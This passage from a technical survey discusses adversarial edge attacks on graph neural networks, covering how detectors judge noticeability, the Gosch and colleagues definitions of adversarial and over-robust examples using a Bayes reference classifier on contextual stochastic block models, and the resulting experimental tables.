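The AUROC does not show how often this would happen, because it ignores the ratio of genuine to false edges. Suppose a defender of Cora sets a cut-off that catches 80% of the false edges and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.89. If the attacker has added 528 edges, the defender flags 422 of them along with 528 genuine ones. If the attacker has added only five edges, all to a single paper, the defender catches four and still flags 528 genuine ones. The AUROC is the same in both cases,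 but in the second the defender would have to check more than a hundred flagged edges for each false one found.

An attack can get a high noticeability score even though no defender could act on it. Jo and colleagues show that HideNSeek's score, an AUROC, stays well above 0.5 when an attack changes 2% of the edges (about 106 in Cora), where the fixed statistical tests mostly detect nothing. A practical detector would also need a low rate of false alarms, which the AUROC does not measure.

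### Attackers who know the detector

If noticeability depends on a detector, an attacker can design the attack around it. Jo and colleagues tested HideNSeek against such an attacker. They generated a fixed set of false edges with PGD, then added them one at a time, either in random order or in the order that kept the noticeability score lowest. On all six graphs, choosing the order lowered HideNSeek's score less than the scores of the fixed tests. On LastFMAsia, its reduction was 85% smaller than that of the next best measure, the KS test on degrees.

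This is a mild form of adaptation. The attacker can choose the order of the edges but cannot replace them, so both versions of the attacked graph are identical once all the edges have been added. In a separate test on Cora, the attacker could select from a larger pool, and HideNSeek's score again fell by less than those of the fixed tests. But PGD had produced that pool without taking LEO into account. Jo and colleagues explain that generating new edges for every budget would have taken too long.

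A harder test would be to build LEO's score into the attack from the start, as Chen and colleagues did with homophily. Their constrained PGD attack cut the best homophily defender's accuracy on Cora to 52.6%, compared with 83.1% under the unconstrained version. LEO should be harder to evade than a homophily filter because it uses more signals, but the reordering experiment cannot measure how much harder.

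A low score is also only as informative as the detector that produced it. The degree regression rates PGD's edges on LastFMAsia as more normal than the genuine ones, but LEO and the homophily regression detect most of PGD's edges. A researcher could therefore call the same attack unnoticeable or not, depending on which detector's results they reported. Requiring a "competent" detector rules out the worst choices, but today's best detector may look naive in a few years, and attacks that passed as unnoticeable would then have to be reclassified. A standard that changes with the detector is acceptable in security work, where the question is whether an attack would succeed against current defences. It is less suitable for defining which of the model's answers count as mistakes, since a better detector doesn't change the right answer.

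Whether a defender can detect a change also doesn't determine whether the change alters the correct label. A false link from a neural-network paper with a hundred citations to a paper on medieval farming would be easy to spot, but the first paper would still clearly be about neural networks. In the earlier example of the paper with a vague abstract, a detector may miss the change if the new theory neighbours use the same vocabulary as the paper, even though theory is now the most reasonable label.

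## Requiring that the true class stays the same

If a change to the graph makes "theory" the most reasonable label for a paper, a model that predicts "theory" has not made a mistake. The fourth definition therefore excludes any change that alters the target's true class. Gosch and colleagues argue for this definition in the most detail.

They argue that a conventional robustness score can give a model credit for wrong answers. The score counts a prediction as robust if no graph in the perturbation set changes it, even if the target's true class is different in some of those graphs. A model that assigns every paper to the same topic would get a perfect score, because no attack can change its predictions. So would a model that ignores links, as long as the attacker can change only links. So when a defence improves the score, a researcher can't tell whether the model has become better at resisting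 false links or just less responsive to links in general. Gosch and colleagues raise this question about existing defences for GNNs.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Let $f$ be the model under attack, $g$ the reference classifier that stands in for the truth, $G$ the original graph and $\tilde{G}$ an altered graph from the perturbation set. Gosch and colleagues call the altered graph an adversarial example for $f$ at node $v$ if it meets three conditions:

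1. $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$. The model and the reference classifier agree about the node before the attack.
2. $g(\tilde{G})_v = g(G)_v$. The reference classifier gives the same answer after the attack.
3. $f(\tilde{G})_v \neq g(G)_v$. The model gives a different answer after the attack.

Requiring $f$ and $g$ to agree on the clean graph excludes ordinary errors from the count. If a model misclassifies a paper on that graph, its accuracy score already reflects the error.

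In an over-robust example, the model and the reference classifier also agree on the clean graph, but the perturbation changes the reference classifier's label, $g(\tilde{G})_v \neq g(G)_v$, and leaves the model's prediction unchanged, $f(\tilde{G})_v = g(G)_v$. The table lists all the cases.

| Before the attack | Reference classifier after the attack | Model after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
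| Model and reference agree | Same class | Same class | Correctly robust |
| Model and reference agree | Same class | New class | Adversarial example |
| Model and reference agree | New class | Same class | Over-robust example |
| Model and reference agree | New class | New class | Neither |
| Model and reference disagree | Any | Any | Ordinary error |

With only two classes, if a model's correct prediction changes along with the reference classifier's, the new prediction is also correct because there is only one other class. Cora has seven topics, so the reference classifier's prediction could change from neural networks to theory while the model's changes to a third topic. The model's new prediction is clearly wrong, but this error fits neither definition.

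In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of judging an attack by a reference classifier. They had images in mind, with human vision as the reference. They pointed out that if two nearby inputs have different labels, a model must change its answer to get both right, and the usual definition would count that change as a weakness. Gosch and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs and added the concept of over-robustness.

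A single fault in a model can produce both adversarial and over-robust examples. Suppose a model assigns papers in some region to neural networks, while the reference classifier assigns them to theory. An attacker who starts from neural-network papers and moves into this region will find over-robust examples. An attacker who starts from theory papers may find adversarial examples there, but only if the data contain theory papers close enough to reach the region within the budget. Otherwise, a search for adversarial examples will miss the fault.

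### When the image changes and the prediction does not

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already studied this failure in images of handwritten digits. They call an altered image an invariance adversarial example if it stays within a set distance of the original and the model classifies it as before, but people see a different digit. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but models trained to be very robust still classify it as a 3.

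To find such images automatically, they took a digit and searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then changed the original to look more like that image. They also made some examples by hand. A group of people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated attack succeeded for 37% of the images and the manual one for 88%.

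Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, it would predict the original label whatever changes an attacker made within that limit. On the altered images, the model agreed with the human labellers in 60% of cases for the automated attack and 12% for the manual one. The second figure is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The guarantee was valid, but it also covered changes that turned one digit into another.

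A better measure of distance is hard to find. If inputs of the same class were always closer together under some measure than inputs of different classes, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

This result also applies to graphs, because the number of changed edges is a distance too. It doesn't rule out every edge budget, though, because it concerns a measure that works for all inputs, however far apart, and a budget only has to be safe for small changes to particular nodes. To find out when a budget is safe, researchers need a reference classifier, and people can't serve as one for graphs as they did for the digits.

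### A random graph with a known best answer

Gosch and colleagues solve this problem by generating graphs from a known recipe, the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM). It creates each node in three steps:

1. Pick one of two classes, each with probability 1/2.
2. Draw the node's features from a Gaussian distribution centred on the mean for that class.
3. Consider each existing node in turn and add a link with probability $p$ if the two nodes share a class, or $q$ if they don't.

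They set $p$ to 0.63% and $q$ to 0.15%. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, this gives the average node about 3.15 links within its class and 0.75 to the other class, close to the figures for Cora. The number of links per node doesn't follow a power law, but most nodes have few links, as in Cora.

$K$ is the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations of the features. A larger $K$ makes the features more informative about the class. At $K = 0.1$, the best possible classifier is right 50.8% of the time from features alone and 89.7% of the time with the graph. At $K = 5$, it is right 99.3% of the time from features alone, so the graph adds little.

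In these experiments, a new node joins a graph whose other nodes all have known classes. The Bayes classifier picks the node's most probable class given all the observable information, which gives it the lowest expected error. Nobody knows the probabilities needed to compute it for real citation graphs, but a CSBM specifies them, and Gosch and colleagues use the Bayes classifier as their reference.

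### Adding up the evidence

The two classes are equally likely beforehand, so the Bayes classifier only compares how probable the new node's features and links would be under each class. Given the class, the features and all the possible links are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with a separate term for each piece of evidence.

Call the classes neural networks and theory, and let $x$ be the new paper's features. The class means are $\mu$ for neural networks and $-\mu$ for theory, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each feature. The paper has $s$ links to neural-network papers and $t$ links to theory papers. If the existing graph has equally many papers on each topic, then

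$$\log\frac{P(\text{neural networks})}{P(\text{theory})} = \frac{2\,\mu\cdot x}{\sigma^2} + (s-t)\,w, \qquad w = \log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

A positive total favours neural networks and a negative total favours theory. With the values above, $\log(p/q)$ is 1.435. The complete weight $w$ is slightly larger, at 1.44, because a link also removes the very weak evidence that its absence would have provided.

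If the features are exactly average for a neural-network paper, they contribute $K^2/2$. For $K = 1.5$ that is 1.125, less than the 1.44 from a single link. If such a paper has two links, both to neural-network papers, its total is $1.125 + 2 \times 1.44$, or about 4.0, which corresponds to a 98% probability for neural networks. The table shows how an attacker can reduce this probability.

| Attacker's edits | Links to neural-network papers | Links to theory papers | Total evidence | Probability of neural networks |
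|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 98% |
| Add one link | 2 | 1 | 2.56 | 93% |
| Add two links | 2 | 2 | 1.13 | 75% |
| Add three links | 2 | 3 | −0.31 | 42% |
| Remove both links | 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 75% |
| Remove both links, add one | 0 | 1 | −0.31 | 42% |

Neural networks remain the more probable topic after the attacker adds two false links, but not after three. Removing a genuine link has the same effect as adding a false one, so any three such edits change the decision. Removals alone can't change it, because the paper has only two links to remove, and without them its features still favour neural networks.

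By the definitions above, a model has been fooled if it switches to theory after two false links, and it is over-robust if it still predicts neural networks after three. The degree-plus-two rule would allow four edits for this paper, but three are enough to change the reference classifier's prediction. Gosch and colleagues found that standard budgets often allow such changes.

The number of edits required also depends on the features, whose contribution has a standard deviation of 1.5 at $K = 1.5$. A neural-network paper whose features are one standard deviation less typical than average would need only two edits, and one whose features are one standard deviation more typical would need four. So even in this simple model, an edge budget based only on a node's degree can't be exactly right for every node.

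### Why robustness need not reduce accuracy

Several studies have reported that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy. Suggala and colleagues attribute this apparent conflict to the usual definition of an attack. The example paper shows how the conflict could arise in a graph. The conventional requirement is that the model still classify it as a neural-network paper after all four permitted edits. Now suppose a new paper, which nobody has tampered with, has the same features, two links to neural-network papers and four to theory papers. There is an 85% probability that it is about theory, so a model that meets the conventional requirement will get most such papers wrong.

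If the definition excludes changes to the class, this conflict disappears. Gosch and colleagues combine three quantities in one objective:

$$\text{standard error} + \lambda\left(\lambda_1 \cdot \text{adversarial loss} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{over-robust loss}\right)$$

The adversarial loss is the probability that an attacker can turn a newly added node into an adversarial example. The over-robust loss is the corresponding probability for over-robust examples. Non-negative weights set how much robustness counts. Gosch and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier is a Bayes classifier, and the set of available models includes one, every model that minimises this objective is also a Bayes classifier. This holds whatever the weights, so the most robust model doesn't need to sacrifice accuracy.

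In the proof, a Bayes classifier agrees with the reference classifier before and after every change, so both of its robustness losses are zero. It also has the lowest possible standard error. Any model that disagrees with it on more than a negligible share of graphs has a higher standard error, and a robustness loss can't be negative, so no such model can reach the same minimum.

The theorem has several assumptions:

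- It covers one new node joining a graph whose other nodes all have known classes.
- Exact ties between classes must be negligibly rare.
- The set of available models has to include a Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs are expressive enough to represent one.
- The objective has to reach its minimum, which ordinary training may not achieve.

The choice of reference classifier matters most. Suggala and colleagues, who proved a similar result for independent data points, point out that the trade-off returns if the reference is not Bayes optimal, because training for accuracy then favours the Bayes classifier while training for robustness favours the reference. Human labellers or a second trained network would probably not be Bayes optimal on a real citation graph, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that robustness can improve there without a loss of accuracy.

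Two Bayes optimal classifiers can disagree about inputs that the data source never produces, because such inputs don't affect the expected error. An attacker may produce those inputs. This problem affects images but not CSBMs, where every pattern of links has a nonzero probability.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that robustness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer never agrees with the reference on a clean graph, so by definition it has no adversarial or over-robust examples. Both robustness losses are zero even though the classifier is wrong as often as possible, so the losses are informative only alongside accuracy.

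### Tasks where the correct answer can be computed

For some tasks, researchers can compute the correct answer exactly, without a probability model. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, trained a GNN called structure2vec to count a graph's connected components, the separate pieces that make it up. They generated 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three components. A simple program can find the true count by following the edges once through the graph. The attacker could add or remove edges only if the count stayed the same.

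Adding a link between two nodes already in the same component can't change the number of components. In some of the successful attacks, the attacker linked two nodes that had been four steps apart. The version of structure2vec in those examples had each node collect information from its neighbours in four rounds, so in principle it could have detected that the two nodes were already connected. In another case, the nodes were only two steps apart.

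The table shows the share of graphs that structure2vec classified correctly, where guessing would give 33%. The genetic attack uses the model's confidence to pick the most damaging sets of edits, which it keeps and recombines. The reinforcement-learning attack has access only to the predicted class.

| Nodes per graph | Rounds in the model | No attack | Random edits | Genetic attack | Reinforcement learning |
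|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 3 | 98.2% | 92.3% | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 85.9% | 91.3% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.9% | 85.7% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2% | 82.8% | 61.1% | 64.7% |

The attacks could not change the true count, so every additional error is real. A model can therefore score above 97% on ordinary test graphs without having learned to count components reliably. The model did much better on the smallest graphs with five rounds, probably because five rounds carry information across most of a graph that size.

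For citation graphs, Dai and colleagues had no program that could supply the true label, so they limited the attacker to deleting a single edge within two steps of the target. An attack that tried every such deletion lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.7% on Cora and from 71.6% to 62.5% on Citeseer. Allowing two edits would have lowered accuracy to 60% or less, but they warned that with so few links per node, larger changes might alter the true label. Later studies of attacks on node classification still allowed many more edits.

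In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) designed attacks for two classic problems that are hard to solve, but for which the effect of certain changes is easy to work out. They call a set of permitted changes sound if the correct answer is known for every altered problem it produces.

One of the problems is satisfiability. A formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. NeuroSAT, a GNN for this task, represents the formula as a graph in which an edge joins a clause to each term it contains. An attack on the formula is therefore an attack on edges. Geisler and colleagues use three rules:

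- If the formula is satisfiable and one solution is known, the attacker may add or remove terms freely as long as every clause keeps a term that is true in that solution.
- If it is unsatisfiable, the attacker may delete terms as long as no clause becomes empty. Each deletion leaves fewer ways to make a clause true, so the formula stays unsatisfiable.
- If it is unsatisfiable, the attacker may also add, remove or alter clauses, provided that some of the remaining clauses already contradict one another.

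For example, "(A or B or not C) and (A or C)" is satisfied when A is true. The attacker can delete B and C and add other terms, but the formula is still satisfiable if A stays in both clauses.

The other problem is the travelling-salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Here the attacker adds a city, so the correct tour changes, but in a predictable way. If the new city $Z$ goes between $A$ and $B$, it lengthens the tour by

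$$\omega(A,Z) + \omega(B,Z) - \omega(A,B)$$

where $\omega$ is the distance between two cities. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ are next to each other on the old shortest tour, and that this detour is smaller for them than for any other pair of cities. The new shortest tour is then the old one with $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$. Any other tour would have a longer detour, and without $Z$ it couldn't be shorter than the old optimum.

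For example, four cities at the corners of a square with 10 km sides have a shortest tour of 40 km. If the attacker adds a city 1 km outside the middle of one side, visiting it between that side's two corners adds about 0.2 km, while visiting it between any other two cities adds at least 3 km. The new shortest tour is therefore known to be about 40.2 km without solving the enlarged problem.

Geisler and colleagues found that small changes easily fooled the neural solvers they tested, and that training on altered problems could improve both robustness and generalisation. In these experiments, the edge budget only limits how far the test problems may differ from the training problems. It isn't needed to preserve the correct answer, because even a heavily altered problem is still valid and its answer is known.

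The travelling-salesman attack also shows that an attack can be fair even if it changes the correct answer, as long as the new answer is known. Geisler and colleagues mention that adding clauses that contradict one another turns a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. A solver that still answered "satisfiable" would be over-robust, because the correct answer would certainly have changed.

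### A false citation does not change what a paper is about

An attacker who joins two connected components changes the true number of components in the graph, but an attacker who adds three false citations to a paper on neural networks doesn't change the paper's topic, because its text stays the same. On this reading, a flipped Bayes decision means that the attacker has destroyed the evidence for the right answer, not that the right answer has changed.

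This objection and its consequences are analysis, not findings from the studies above. Gosch and colleagues partly account for the objection by basing the correct answer on what the graph and features support, although they also refer to true labels changing.

The CSBM itself supports the objection. It samples a node's class first and then samples links that depend on that class, so an attacker who edits the links afterwards doesn't change the class. The edits change the class probability calculated by someone who assumes every link is genuine.

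Treating every link as genuine is the best policy only if attacks are rare. In the worked example, the paper with two neural-network links and three theory links had a 42% probability of being about neural networks. Suppose an attacker has given some new papers three extra links to random papers on the other topic. Only about 3% of untouched neural-network papers have exactly three theory links, so an attacker could well have added the three on a paper with these features. If the attacker has altered more than about 2.5% of new papers, neural networks becomes the more probable topic again. A model that predicts neural networks for this paper is over-robust by Gosch and colleagues' definition, but at that rate of attack it would be right about such papers more often than the reference classifier.

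Despite this objection, the conventional robustness score is still flawed. Suppose a genuine theory paper and an altered neural-network paper have the same features and the same links. Any model would receive identical information about both, so it would misclassify at least one. If it classifies both as theory, the attack on the neural-network paper has succeeded, but the error is poor evidence of a flaw in the model. Studies should count such cases when they measure how much harm attackers can do, but should not treat them as avoidable errors when they compare the quality of models.

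The appropriate reading depends on what determines the class. For connected components, satisfiability and shortest tours, the correct class or solution depends on the structure itself, so changing the structure can change the answer. The definition also fits an application described by Gosch and colleagues, in which someone takes over a genuine social-media account and tries to stay undetected. The account has changed from genuine to malicious, and its new links are evidence of that, but an over-robust model would still classify it as genuine.

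The definition fits less well when something outside the graph determines the class. Dai and colleagues give the example of a criminal who connects with other people on social networks to deceive a model that predicts creditworthiness. The new connections don't make him more likely to repay a loan. But with enough of them, a reference classifier that relies on links would classify him as creditworthy, and the changed graph would no longer count as an adversarial example, even though a lender who approved his loan would still lose the money. Similarly, a false entry in a database of protein interactions doesn't change what a protein does.

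In some applications, the same change to a graph could alter the true class or leave it unchanged. If a political blog starts linking to blogs on the other side, its author may have changed their views, or someone may have inserted the links without the author's knowledge. Both cases produce the same graph, so a reference classifier that uses only the graph has to assign the blog the same class in each.

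## How often standard budgets change the true class

Gosch and colleagues used CSBM graphs, with the Bayes classifier as the reference, to count how often standard edge budgets let an attacker change a node's class, defined as the most probable class given all the information in the graph. They also measured how much of a GNN's apparent robustness comes from keeping its original prediction after the class has changed.

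### Attacking 10,000 new nodes

For each of eight values of $K$, the distance between the class means, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes with edge probabilities fitted to Cora. They trained the models on 80% of the nodes and used the other 20%, which were absent from the graph during training, to choose the models' settings. They then added one new node, attacked it and restored the original graph, repeating this 1,000 times per graph for a total of 10,000 targets for each $K$. The attacker could change only the target's own links, with a budget ranging from one edge to the target's degree plus two.

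To look for class changes, they used the whole budget to link the target to nodes of the other class, then computed the Bayes classifier's prediction. They chose the nodes whose features most resembled the target's. This choice makes the attack weak against a GNN, because the new neighbours hardly alter the mix of features, but it doesn't affect the Bayes classifier, which uses only the neighbours' classes. The table shows the percentage of targets whose class changed. The last two rows give the Bayes classifier's accuracy before any attack.

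| Budget | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 38.2 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 edges | 73.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Target's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
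| Accuracy, features only | 59.0 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy, features and links | 90.3 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |

At $K = 1$, about one node in eleven changes its true class after one false link, and nearly half do after three. With the degree-plus-two budget that Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack, an attacker can change almost every node's true class.

The formula for the Bayes classifier explains why just two extra edits raise the figure from 55.4% to 99.4%. Suppose all of a paper's genuine links go to its own class. A budget equal to its degree lets the attacker add one false link for every genuine one, so the links cancel out and only the features determine the class. With two more edits, the false links outnumber the genuine ones by two, which adds 2.88 to the evidence for the wrong class. At $K = 1$, the features outweigh that for fewer than 1% of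 nodes. If a paper already had links to the other class, its class is even easier to change.

As the features become more informative, the links matter less and the percentages fall. At $K = 5$, even the largest budget changes the class of only 9.1% of nodes. But at $K = 3$, where the features alone give 92.6% accuracy, the degree-plus-two budget still changes the class of half the nodes. Links seem to matter a good deal in Cora, since the network that ignored them in Chen and colleagues' experiments was far less accurate than the best GNNs.

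### What the percentages are lower bounds on

Gosch and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they tried only one altered graph per node and budget. If that graph changed the node's true class, the perturbation set contained at least one graph that did so. Otherwise, another graph in the set might still have changed the class.

A different choice of edits could not raise the percentages much on these graphs. The paper's theorem on CSBMs, mentioned earlier, shows that no edit changes a node's most probable class faster than adding a link to the other class or removing one to its own. An attacker who spends the whole budget on such edits has therefore done the most that the budget allows, so the percentages should be close to exact for nodes that the Bayes classifier got right before the attack. They are more useful as lower bounds for studies with larger budgets, because a larger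 perturbation set contains all the graphs in the smaller one.

The figures are also percentages of nodes, not of permitted graphs. A result of 99.4% means that for nearly every node, at least one graph within the budget changes the node's true class. Other permitted graphs may leave the class unchanged, since about half of the nodes an attacker could link to belong to the target's own class, and links to them would only strengthen the target's membership in it.

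The result does not depend much on the attack. Gosch and colleagues repeated the count with other attacks. They aimed these at a neural network that ignores links, so that each attack would use its whole budget without succeeding. At $K = 1$ and the degree-plus-two budget, links to random nodes of the other class changed the true class of 99.2% of targets, and Nettack's edits changed 90.1%. Nettack's share dropped to 63.9% at $K = 0.1$. Its surrogate model learns little from the features there because they are so uninformative, so Nettack sometimes proposes links to the target's own class.

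A model can pass a conventional robustness test by keeping the same prediction under every change of up to three edges. At $K = 1$, such a model gives the wrong answer on 47% of the altered graphs that Gosch and colleagues built with that budget.

### Measuring robustness past the class change

A model might still give way long before the class changes, in which case the class-changing graphs would hardly affect its score. Gosch and colleagues therefore measured how far each model's robustness extends past the change. They first divide the number of edge changes that a prediction withstands by the node's degree, then average over the test nodes:

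$$R(f) = \frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{v \in V'} \frac{\text{changes withstood at } v}{\deg(v)}$$

Here $V'$ is the set of test nodes, without the few that have no links. $R(f)$ is the conventional score. A second score, $R(f,g)$, uses the same formula but stops counting at a node once the reference classifier $g$ changes its answer. Over-robustness is the share of the conventional score that this removes:

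$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Suppose there are two test papers and the budget equals the degree.

| Paper | Links | Changes the model withstands | Changes the reference withstands | Share in $R(f)$ | Share in $R(f,g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The averages are 0.75 for $R(f)$ and 0.5 for $R(f,g)$, so $R^{\text{over}}$ is $1 - 0.5/0.75$, or one third. All of it comes from paper A, where the model's prediction stayed the same for two edits too many. On paper B the prediction changed one edit too early, which is an ordinary adversarial example.

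A result of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of predictions are over-robust. A fragile model can also get a low result, because its prediction usually changes after very few edits, before the true class does. To account for this, Gosch and colleagues also compute $R(f,g)/R(g)$, the share of the reference classifier's own robustness that the model achieves, and combine it with $1 - R^{\text{over}}$ in a harmonic mean. In the example, $R(g)$ is 0.75, so both quantities and their harmonic mean are two thirds.

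### Weak and strong attacks on the same models

The next table gives over-robustness at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the target's degree. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The GR-BCD attack uses the gradient of the model under attack, whereas Nettack selects its edits using a surrogate model. Label propagation spreads known labels along the links.

| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD | Accuracy, no attack |
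|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 71.5% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% | 77.6% |
| Neural network that ignores links | 35.6% | 26.4% | – | 57.2% |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7% | 5.4% | – | 89.2% |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 86.1% |
| Link-ignoring network with label propagation | 14.8% | 6.9% | – | 88.8% |

Under the weak attack, nearly a third of the GCN's measured robustness was to edits made after a node's true class had changed. The limit for this share is 35.6%, the result for the network that ignores links. Edge changes can't alter that network's predictions, so it withstands the whole budget at every node. No other model can keep its answer for longer on the same node if the attack chooses its edits without regard to the model. The GCN's share was only about five points below the limit, so against this attack it behaved almost as if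 the false links weren't there.

Nettack chooses links that the GCN reacts to, so the prediction usually changes sooner and less of the robustness score lies beyond the point where the true class changes. At $K = 2$, the GCN's over-robustness was 14.1% under the weak attack and 0.8% under Nettack. With the same budget, the same GCN can keep its prediction after the true class has changed when the false neighbours have familiar features, and change it too early when they don't.

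Gosch and colleagues claim that common perturbation sets contain both true adversarial examples and graphs whose class has changed. They attribute both to the low degree of most nodes, whose class depends on only a few edges. With a budget of one edge at $K = 1$, about 91% of nodes keep their class whatever the attacker does, so most successful attacks with that budget would be real errors by the model. The results therefore don't show that earlier attacks were harmless or that GNNs are robust.

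Nettack's degree test hardly changed over-robustness on graphs with power-law degrees. Under the weak attack, over-robustness was about the same on those graphs as on the CSBMs, so the CSBMs' unrealistic degrees don't explain the over-robustness.

### Why spreading known labels helps

Label propagation reduced the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% under the weak attack and from 11.4% to 3.6% under Nettack. It starts from a table $Y$ with a row for each node and a column for each class. A node with a known label has a 1 in the column for its class and zeros elsewhere. Each round then computes

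$$F^{(t)} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,Y$$

where $A$ records the links and $D$ the degrees. The first term collects the neighbours' current scores, and the second pulls each node back towards its starting row. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the neighbours count. After the last round, each node gets the class with the highest score. On its own, the method uses no features at all. To combine it with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues fill the rows of unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predicted probabilities.

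Suppose a new paper has two links to papers labelled neural networks, and an attacker has added four links to papers labelled theory. The GCN still gives neural networks a probability of 0.8 because all six neighbours have similar words. If each neighbour also has six links, each neighbour gets a weight of 1/6. With $\alpha = 0.7$, one round gives neural networks a score of $0.7 \times 2/6 + 0.3 \times 0.8$, or 0.47, and theory $0.7 \times 4/6 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 0.53. The predicted class is now theory. The Bayes classifier would also choose theory if the paper's features were typical of a neural-network paper at $K = 1.5$.

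The labels help because the Bayes classifier in a CSBM needs the neighbours' classes, and the neighbours' features add nothing once those are known. The GCN learned from the training labels, but when it makes a prediction it receives only features and has to infer the neighbours' classes from them. At $K = 0.5$ a node's features reveal its class only 59% of the time, so it loses much of this information. This also explains the gain in accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%.

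In Gosch and colleagues' detailed results, label propagation lowers the GCN's test accuracy by about a point once $K$ reaches 3, for example from 96.0% to 94.7% at $K = 5$, although they write that it does not reduce test accuracy. At these values of $K$, the features are so informative that giving the neighbours extra weight slightly lowers accuracy. Conditions were also ideal for label propagation, because almost every neighbour of a new node had a known label.

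### More than ten false links to a paper with one

No Bayes classifier is available for Cora-ML, so Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness there. Instead, they counted how many false links could be added to a paper before a GCN's prediction for it changed, and compared this number with the paper's degree. They set aside 40 papers per topic for testing and 40 for validation, and trained the GCN on the rest, using all their labels. The test papers were added to the graph only after training.

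The attack was a multi-class version of the weak attack. For each wrong topic, it linked the target to the most similar papers on that topic, one at a time, until the GCN's prediction changed or it had added 128 links. It measured similarity after multiplying the papers' features by the GCN's first weight matrix.

Most predictions stayed the same even after the paper was given several times as many false links as it had genuine ones. For papers with a single link, the median was over ten false links. In a CSBM with $K = 1.5$, a typical neural-network paper with one genuine link and ten false ones would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being about neural networks. On the CSBM graphs with $K$ of at most 3, the Bayes classifier's answer changed on average after no more edits than the node had links.

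This suggests over-robustness, but the comparison is imperfect because each CSBM node has 21 random features, whereas a Cora-ML record covers a vocabulary of 2,879 words. If an abstract makes the topic obvious, ten odd citations shouldn't change the label, and a GCN that keeps its prediction is correct. The attack also picks false neighbours with similar words, so a person who read all the abstracts might see no reason to change the label either. Gosch and colleagues claim only that some of the most resistant quarter of predictions are probably over-robust. They think the GCN's known vulnerability comes from the least resistant quarter.

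The number of false links needed also depends on which wrong topic is chosen. The appendix plots that show individual papers by degree give the number for whichever topic needed the most, and the Cora-ML result appears to follow the same convention. An attacker who was free to choose the topic could often have succeeded with fewer false links.

Comparing models that are about equally accurate provides more suggestive evidence. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 87.1% of the test papers correctly, the GCN with label propagation 86.7% and label propagation alone 84.0%. Label propagation alone generally changed its prediction after less than half as many false links as the GCN, and the combined model fell in between. The results for Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed were similar. So a model can be much less resistant to false links than the GCN and still classify clean papers about as well. This doesn't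 show which model is right about an altered paper, because clean test papers rarely have ten links to the wrong topic.

When only 20 papers per topic had labels, the GCN's predictions became even harder to change. On all four citation graphs, predictions for papers with one link withstood more than 40 false links on average for the most resistant wrong topic. On Pubmed, most predictions withstood all 128 false links. Adding label propagation to the GCN still reduced this resistance, but label propagation alone no longer worked, with an accuracy of 15.1% on Cora-ML. A model trained on so few labels probably doesn't assess false links better than one trained on nearly all of them, yet it would score as more robust in a conventional test.

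### When the ranking of models changes

Researchers often use robustness scores to rank models or defences. The ranking would still be right if graphs with a changed true class inflated every score equally.

Gosch and colleagues found that how much correcting for class changes alters the robustness ranking of models depends on the attack. Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the conventional ranking was similar to the one based on $R(f,g)$, and models changed places only if their scores were close. Under DICE, which here added links to random nodes of the other class, the two rankings differed considerably. Label propagation appeared to be the least robust method by a wide margin on the conventional score, but after the correction it was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5 and still competitive at $K = 1$.

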